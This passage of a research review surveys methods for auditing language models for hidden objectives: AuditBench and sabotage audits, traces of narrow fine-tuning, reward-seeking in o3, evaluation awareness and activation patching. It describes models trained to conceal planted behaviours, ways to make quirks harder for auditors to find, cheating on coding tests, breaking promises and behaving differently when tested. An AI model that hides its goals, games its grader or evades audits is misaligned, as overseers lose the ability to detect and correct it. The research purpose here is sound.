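Mentioning chocolate was one of the rewarded biases, but the bias features contributed only weakly to it, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from features that respond to recipes in general. The network had apparently learned a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in addition to the general objective. An auditor who answered "it pleases reward models" would get full marks, but that answer omits habits that also affect the model's behaviour and would probably persist if the general objective disappeared.

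### Success rates across many planted behaviours

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model learned to conceal the behaviour by imitating answers that did not reveal it, and the other also learned from confessions marked as bad answers.

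The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and, in most configurations, had one extra tool. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Each rate below is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
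| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three prompting methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. Without the helper, the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have tried continuing plain text, it never did.

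Whether tools that read or change activations helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and concealment by imitation, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned both the behaviour and concealment from examples, the average differed from chat alone by less than a percentage point. On the models that had also learned from bad answers, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

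Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues steered models towards honesty by computing a vector from pairs of honest and dishonest answers and adding it at every token. This hurt the audits because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A confession obtained by steering is therefore weak evidence of what the unsteered model pursues.

In other cases the agent failed to use evidence that the tool had found. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about coding. The agent did better with the model that opposed AI regulation. When that model had learned from documents and imitated examples of concealment, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16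 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools that used a helper.

Other benchmarks suggest that the value of reading activations depends on how much a model reveals in its answers. *Pando* (2026) plants a decision rule, such as when to buy a car, in models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every method that used the network's internals. When they were missing or misleading, methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, stood out.

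In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 medical models, each with one of three planted biases: choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, choosing a more aggressive treatment for young patients, or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. All three activation tools helped to find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Auditors who relied on prompting did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias more often (correlation 0.79).

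### Traces left by narrow training

The main objection to all these results is that planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models with the versions from which researchers had made them. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

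$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right).$$

Although the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, between 20% and 80% of the words decoded from the average activation difference concerned the subject of the training. Adding this difference to the activations as a steering vector made a model write text like its training data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. When it was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it included a cat.

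An AI agent with this information and five questions to the models identified the broad objective of 91% of them, and it identified 82% without asking any questions. With 50 questions but no activations, it identified 39%. This standard was easy to meet, since naming the topic was enough for a model trained on false facts about baking. On a stricter standard that required specific details, the agent succeeded on 30% of the models with activations and five questions, and on 1% with 50 questions alone.

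Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained version's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original version's, the same kind of edit that Liao and Cao made to the pendulum's energy. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third model because replacing other directions was also disruptive.

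Training a model for general conversation left few or no such traces, so an objective that emerged from broad training might be much harder to read than a planted one. The results from *AuditBench* are consistent with this, since activation tools helped most on models that had learned from documents, as 20 of these 33 models did. The comparison also requires an earlier version of the model, though not a closely matched one. The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the final model with a version from before chat training.

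### Whether mixing in other data solves the problem

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose mixing ordinary pretraining text into the narrow training data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent no longer identified even the broad topic on average. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, so part of the improvement may come from planting a weaker behaviour.

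Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to separate the two effects. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Mixing therefore didn't reliably hide a quirk from this tool when the quirk's strength was held roughly constant.

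Mixing can also leave traces of its own. Wang and colleagues added ordinary chat data to the training of their medical models, and in all six comparisons the models' written reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% before. Their unmixed models had almost no readable traces in the activations to begin with, so they advise against mixing unless there is some other reason for it. They recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones instead:

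$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and became too weak for the study's purposes only at 0.6 and below. Moving the weights back towards their original values also restored most of the medical accuracy lost in training.

Szablewski and colleagues hid quirks more successfully by training a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in directly trained ones. They suggest that the new model avoids the unnatural style of the original training data because it learns only from another model's ordinary answers. But a quirk that is harder to find isn't necessarily more realistic, since nobody knows how easy a naturally acquired objective would be to find.

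### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can test tools on natural behaviour without knowing its full cause, by checking whether the tools predict the effect of a particular change to the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for surprising answers and then edited the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

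They then showed an AI agent the original conversation and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped to find planted behaviours. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

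This is some evidence that success on planted behaviours doesn't carry over to natural ones, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The agent could already see the behaviour in the conversation, whereas an auditor of a planted objective has to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues' result also covers only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene might simply run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

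### Audits before release

Developers also audit models in which they haven't planted an objective. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic checked it for problems such as hidden goals and flattery. Auditors don't know in advance what such a model contains, so a clean result could mean that it has none of these problems or that the audit missed them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's methods on models with a known problem to estimate how much the methods would miss. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not learned to conceal their behavior. In *AuditBench*, which used models that had learned concealment, the agent's average success rate across tools was only 22.2%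 on the hardest group.

A released model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, safety evaluators increasingly respond by steering models away from this awareness.

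The method resembles subtracting the cheese vector from the maze policy. A developer computes a vector from activations on inputs that look like tests and inputs that look like real use, subtracts it while the model goes through the safety tests, and records how often the model misbehaves. Random vectors of the same size serve as a control. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Intervention | Share of runs with misbehaviour |
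|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Random vectors | 2% |
| Vector for being tested, subtracted | 9% |

The ordinary tests would have made the model look safer than it is, and disturbance alone would explain only one of the eight percentage points of added misbehaviour. The developer would also need to check that the vector contains nothing else, such as a general tendency to refuse requests. If misbehaviour stayed at 2%, the model might behave as well in use as in tests, or the vector might have captured only part of how the network represents being tested. A model might also detect the steering and respond to it.

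Researchers can check whether suppressing a model's awareness of being tested works by planting a behaviour that depends on that awareness. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Suppressing the awareness should make the type hints disappear, and a steering vector did make the model act as if it were in real use. The researchers trained the model first on documents describing the test-only behaviour and then on the behaviour itself, to imitate how it might arise naturally. Because the behaviour was still planted, the model's representation of being tested may be easier to suppress than one that arose in ordinary training.

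Models may also have more than one kind of awareness of being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the language model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. If this reasoning affects its behaviour, suppressing both kinds at once could make the model more compliant in some tests and less compliant in others, and the average might hardly change. A developer who looked only at the average would then wrongly conclude that awareness of being tested made no difference.

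## What retraining shows, and what each approach costs

Steering is one way to test a model that may recognise tests, and changing its weights is another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether reinforcement learning had taught OpenAI's model o3 to put its grader's approval ahead of what its users or developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, both objectives produce the same answers, just as "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour in CoinRun's training levels.

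Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs and comparing what the copies did.

### Giving o3 false beliefs about its grader

They started from four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic articles, memos and style guides, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of Python code and another authority prefers the opposite. The documents describe only these preferences, because a model could simply imitate any behaviour they described.

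The three style choices have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The other authorities were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. If $R$ is the rate at which a model uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants the opposite}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{other wants } f),$$

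where $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the log odds of the rate. A model that ignores both authorities scores 0, and one that sides with the grader scores above 0.

An earlier version of the test failed because its documents mentioned only one authority. When the documents stated that EU law favors comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions. Putting the two authorities in conflict removes this ambiguity.

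Testing each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies, to cover six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. On average across 14 coding tasks, copies of later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly. For all three pairs that included the grader, the estimated probability that the gap between the two authorities grew from the first checkpoint to the last was 1.000. The gaps in the other three pairs changed comparatively little. On a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

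Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model can get the rights it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and it can finish the job only by using that tool. These are the rates at which the fine-tuned models broke the promise, with the gap worked out from the rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log odds |
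|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before any fine-tuning, so the 87% does not mean that the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly lowered the rate, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and so made the model more likely to consider it. A second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

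### How far the controls go

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the version tested scored as favouring the authority it was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

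They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

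A late checkpoint might side with the grader more often just because it considers the documents more, and its written reasoning did mention them more often. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. But on ten of the tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

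All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

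### Why a prompt was not enough

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken much less compute than retraining. Højmark and colleagues tried this, but models often ignored the statement unless they were also instructed to consider it. The size of the effect also depended on whether the statement was in the system, developer or user prompt, and the most effective position differed between models. In a few cases, the model wrote that the conflict looked like a test and then chose against the grader's preference.

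The prompts showed no increase in reward-seeking between the early and late checkpoints, and on many comparisons the effect shrank. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a reason to distrust the prompts, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow and the fine-tuned copies showed an increase. Their expectation is weak support, since the experiment was supposed to test it. Two better reasons to distrust the prompts are the dependence on position and a separate finding that the late checkpoint followed instructions in general less reliably, which would reduce the effect of any statement in a prompt.

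Fine-tuning has its own problem because the conclusions concern the original model, but the measurements come from altered copies. Some copies produced garbled text, which the researchers discarded. They did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad set of unrelated prompts. A side effect cancels out of the gap if it is the same in both copies of a pair, but not if it depends on the documents' direction or grows with the amount of earlier training.

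Editing activations might avoid both problems, but the experimenter would first have to find where the model represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, and that steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the model used the representation, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow the grader or the developers if the two conflicted.

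### Changing what the policy is trained on

The o3 study used fine-tuning as a measurement tool. Researchers more often retrain policies to find out which training conditions produce a goal, which they cannot learn by intervening on a single finished network. Besides the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels. The larger that share, the less often the agents ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

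Retraining shows that the coin's fixed position was a cause of the failure, and that the same kind of network can learn to recognise a coin anywhere. Only tests on the original agent can show whether it could do so too.

The maze policy is one of 15 networks trained with cheese placed in regions of different sizes, from a single corner square to a 15 by 15 block. Comparing the networks helped show which of the regression results for the mouse were general. But with only one network for each region size, a difference between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance.

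Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed how training weights its levels. Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose that 1% of CoinRun levels have a moved coin, that getting the coin earns a reward of 1, and that an agent which always goes right misses only the moved coins. Its average reward is 0.99. If training tends to stall within 0.02 of the best possible score, it can end with this agent.

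Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Minimax-regret training makes the largest regret as small as possible, so it concentrates on the levels where the agent does worst by this measure. The agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 on levels with a moved coin, however rare they are, so training that gets within 0.02 of the optimum can't produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In grid worlds, they found that existing regret-based methods led to less goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, but did not always find a policy with minimal regret. The approach also needs a level generator able to produce levels that expose the wrong goal.

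### The same training with different random seeds

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to have learned colour instead of shape. To see whether this always happened, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the training in a simplified maze. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. They then ran each agent on the same 1,000 test levels.

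Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents probably differed because they receive images as separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid also detects a green line, so it appears to be choosing by shape.

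On black backgrounds, a new set of 100 agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. Differences in this preference explained 56% of the variation among agents in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line but a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

From these results, someone who knows only the training recipe can say that the next agent is about as likely to favour red as green. Running that agent on levels with one line of each colour shows which it favours, and takes far less computation than training another agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed both methods, since they tested each retrained agent with its weights fixed.

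They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of these was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If an outcome occurs in 1 of 500 runs, the probability that 100 runs include at least one case is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

A 95% chance would require about 1,500 runs. A developer who trains a single large model learns little about such outcomes from a handful of smaller runs, so they have to test the large model directly.

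Language models can also diverge from the same starting point. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model choose its own rewards during training. The runs used 60 seeds, with the same prompts in the same order. They all ended somewhat differently, and the models took on identities from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". This was a toy project with an unusual reward, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training runs differ.

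Other comparisons vary the order of training. From such comparisons, Brown and Young conclude that salient features drive how agents generalise to new environments.

### When a goal appears during training

Saved checkpoints can provide some of this evidence without retraining. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues tested checkpoints of their agent and found that its internal plans appeared at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation time. This supports the view that the agent uses the extra time for planning. But two abilities can also develop together because both depend on a third, so the edits to the finished agent's plans remain the stronger evidence.

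A series of checkpoints shows that a trait became more common during training, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

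Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full course of training multiplies the weight of a strategy by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, if the strategy is useful throughout. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, but starts out 1,000 times rarer than simple habits that each work in only one. With a single environment, both grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 1,000 times more common. If the same training is split evenly between two environments, each habit grows by only $e^5 \approx 148$ and ends up about seven times more common than working out what the grader rewards. With four environments, each habit grows by only $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, and working out what the grader rewards ends up nearly twice as common as any one habit.

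The example assumes that habits learned in one environment are useless in the others and that the general strategy earns just as much reward as a habit. If habits carry over, training in more varied environments favours the general strategy less. A direct test would be to train several models with the same total compute but different numbers of environments, then measure reward-seeking in each.

### What the computing costs

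The Leela experiments show what a large frozen-weight study costs. Patching each of 64 squares in each of 15 layers, for 22,500 puzzles, takes

$$64 \times 15 \times 22{,}500 = 21.6 \text{ million}$$

forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output. A pass takes about two operations per parameter for each square, so with 109 million parameters the total is

$$2 \times 109{,}000{,}000 \times 64 \times 21{,}600{,}000 \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$$

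operations. An A100, a common data-centre chip, can perform at most $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ of these per second. At 30% of that speed, the job takes about 54 minutes. This is an estimate for one set of patches. Jenner and colleagues report about a day of computing for all their experiments.

The 15 maze networks were trained for 200 million steps each, or 3 billion in all. One pass of this network takes roughly $10^9$ operations. If every step involves one pass to choose an action and three rounds of learning, each requiring about as much computation as three passes, training takes around $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a hundred times the Leela figure. The gap is wider in practice because the game also has to run and small networks use a chip inefficiently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed about 40 GPU hours to train one agent in a similar maze, so 15 agents would take about 600 hours.

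Leela and the mouse are different networks, so a fairer comparison uses only the mouse. Mini and colleagues studied a layer with 128 channels. Ablating each channel in 200 mazes takes 25,600 forward passes. The arithmetic alone would take an A100 less than a second.

A simpler environment can make retraining practical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's changes to the maze cut a run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so training 100 agents took about 67 GPU hours instead of 4,000. They acknowledge that agents may learn less general behaviour in an environment with so little variety.

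Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 20 million tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, this takes roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations per copy, or $2 \times 10^{19}$ for a set of 36. The four o3 checkpoints needed 144 copies and about 600,000 test answers. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so outsiders cannot convert this into operations.

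These comparisons leave out the original training of Leela or o3, which a researcher can skip if someone else has already done it. They also count only successful experiments, though both approaches involve many trial runs.

### Estimating thousands of patches from one gradient

For a large language model with long inputs, patching every position in every layer one at a time can be too slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs the network on the two inputs $x$ and $x'$, then computes the gradient of the outcome $M$ with respect to every activation in the run on $x$. The effect of patching the activations $h$ at one place is then approximately

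$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} \approx \big(h(x') - h(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h(x)}.$$

Computing the gradient takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Each Leela puzzle would therefore need the equivalent of four passes instead of 960, and the computation would take about 13 seconds instead of an hour.

The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly, which is accurate only for small changes. A unit whose output equals its input $x$ but can't go below 0 or above 1 could explain why the mouse's steering vectors each worked in only one direction. If $x$ is 1.4 and a patch lowers it to 0.2, the unit's output falls from 1 to 0.2, a change of −0.8. But the gradient at 1.4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The same can happen in an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one square, since a small change hardly affects it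 while a full patch might redirect it completely.

Errors also occur in the other direction. If $x$ is 0.9 and a patch lowers it to −2, the estimate is −2.9 but the true change is −0.9. Small errors also matter more when effects cancel. If a component raises the outcome by 2.0 along one path through the network and lowers it by 1.9 along another, its total effect is 0.1. A 10% error on either path is larger than this total, and can make a component that matters appear irrelevant or reverse the sign of its estimated effect.

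Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations reduces the first kind of error. For the patch from 1.4 to 0.2, the gradients at 1.25, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.35 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average, 0.75, multiplied by the change of −1.2 gives −0.9, close to the true −0.8. This takes four gradients instead of one, and the points must lie between the activations of the component being patched, so doing it separately for every component would undo much of the reduction in computation.

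A sensible procedure is to rank the components by the estimate and then patch the highest-ranked ones. This corrects overestimates but doesn't find components with large effects that the estimate ranked low. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked components shows how common these are. If 5 of 100 sampled components have large effects, there are probably many more among the thousands that nobody tested.

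### The work that people do

These methods often take more of researchers' time than computing time. Before patching Leela, Jenner and colleagues had to guess that the network stores future moves on the squares involved, choose suitable puzzles, and find a way to alter each position without giving away the answer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand. At an assumed 15 minutes per channel, that is 24 hours of a researcher's time, more than 20 times the estimated time for the Leela sweep on one chip.

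Researchers must repeat some of this work for every network. The channel numbers that pick out cheese in one network don't do so in a network trained from another seed, although automatic labelling helped in Sokoban. A behavioural test is much easier to reuse, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could give all their agents the same 1,000 levels.

Retraining still requires hypotheses. Nobody would vary the coin's position without suspecting that it matters, and the o3 study could compare only the authorities its designers thought of. If o3 mainly follows something else, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, the experiment would not have revealed it. Højmark and colleagues also manually vetted the 24 imaginary worlds behind their documents on coding style.

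The choice of method depends first on whether the question concerns one finished network or the training that produced it:

| Question | Method | Main cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two goals does this policy follow? | Change the input so that the goals conflict | Designing the test; little computing | How the policy represents the goal, if it does |
| Which activations does this policy use to choose? | Patching or ablation, with gradients to make a shortlist | Hypotheses and well-matched inputs | Whether other networks work the same way |
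| Can this policy pursue a different target? | Steering, or patching in another target | Finding where to edit | Whether the edit changed a belief or a preference |
| Does the policy's behaviour depend on a belief that a prompt can't change convincingly? | Fine-tune copies on opposite beliefs | Writing the documents, and at least two copies per comparison | Side effects of the fine-tuning |
| When did the goal appear? | Test saved checkpoints with their weights fixed | Repeating the test for each checkpoint | What caused it to appear |
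| Does a certain training condition produce the goal? | Train with and without it, using several seeds for each | Full training runs | What any one of the networks uses |
| How often does the same training produce a different goal? | Train with many seeds and test every agent | Hundreds of runs or more if the outcome is rare | Which goal an untested network has |

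## How an intervention can mislead

Experimenters edit a policy's activations to learn how the unedited policy works. An edit shows this only if the edited network produces its output in the same way as the unedited one, and even a large, clean change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that it does. An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged can also mislead, because the network may have a backup for whatever the experimenter removed.

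### Activations that no input produces

Suppose two activations, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius $r$. In one run the point is at the right-hand edge, and in another it is at the top. Copying the vertical value from the second run into the first gives a point $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$ from the centre. This point lies outside the circle, although both values came from ordinary runs.

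In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching individual activations eventually produces combinations of values that do not occur naturally, unless the natural values fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on trained networks, including adding the average difference between two sets of runs to the activations. All three moved the activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

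They give a small example of the harm this can do. A layer receives four numbers $h_1, \dots, h_4$ and has three units, none of which can go below zero:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of input. The steering vector, the average class A input minus the average class B input, is $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0,\, -0.5)$.

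| Input to the layer | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

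Steering makes the network classify both class B inputs as class A. But for the first input, the whole sum comes from $u_3$, which is never active on a natural input. An experimenter who recorded only the class would think the vector had triggered the network's usual way of recognising class A. Moving the steered activations to the nearest mixture of the two natural class A inputs, $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 1,\, 0)$, brings the sum back to zero.

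An edit can also look harmless in the situations tested but do harm in others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a class C, which the network chooses when a separate context signal is strong enough. Without the edit, the signal has to exceed 1.25. After the edit on the first class B input, 0.75 is enough, so an experimenter who tried only weaker signals would not notice the change.

Unusual activations don't always matter. For example, if later layers respond only to a number's sign, a size far outside the normal range has no effect. Grant and colleagues argue that the harm done by unusual activations depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Writing an outsized value into channel 55 of the maze policy is a fair way to show that someone can redirect the mouse, but it is weaker evidence about how the mouse normally finds cheese.

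One precaution is to list the units that are active in edited runs but never in natural ones, which would have exposed $u_3$. Another is to use edits that stay close to natural activations. In a synthetic test, Grant and colleagues chose the directions to patch by penalising the distance from natural activations that had the intended values. This reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still had the predicted effect more than 99% of the time. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

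### Backups that hide a cause

Suppose an agent has two detectors, $a$ and $b$, for the same target. Each outputs 1 when the target is present, and the agent's tendency to approach is $y = \min(1, a + b)$.

| Detectors ablated | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either detector does nothing, and ablating both destroys the behaviour. An experimenter who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Restoring either detector in a run without the target, by contrast, brings back the whole behaviour. With $Y(\cdot)$ for the output after ablating the components in brackets, the interaction between the two is

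$$I = Y(a, b) - Y(a) - Y(b) + Y(\text{neither}) = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1.$$

It would be zero if their effects simply added up.

Trained networks have backup components. After "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Ann". Attention heads called Name Movers copy the right name to the output, and earlier researchers found that other heads could take over when the Name Movers were disabled. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much this takeover distorts patching results in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, one with a repeated name and one without, and recorded the right name's score minus the wrong name's.

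Copying one Name Mover head's activations into a run on the prompt without the repetition raised this score by 2.58. Corrupting the same head in a run on the original prompt lowered the score by only 0.29. The difference of about 2.28 is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. The head ranked first in importance among the model's 144 heads by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

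Other heads had the opposite problem. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when the researchers corrupted them. Only one of the nine ranked that high when the researchers restored them one at a time, because the heads that use their output lacked the other inputs they needed.

Some heads become more important once others are removed. Removing the Name Movers raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, and another head, which normally hurts the model's performance, began to help. Yet three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect before and after the removal, so a component that functions like another won't necessarily replace it. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works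 but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

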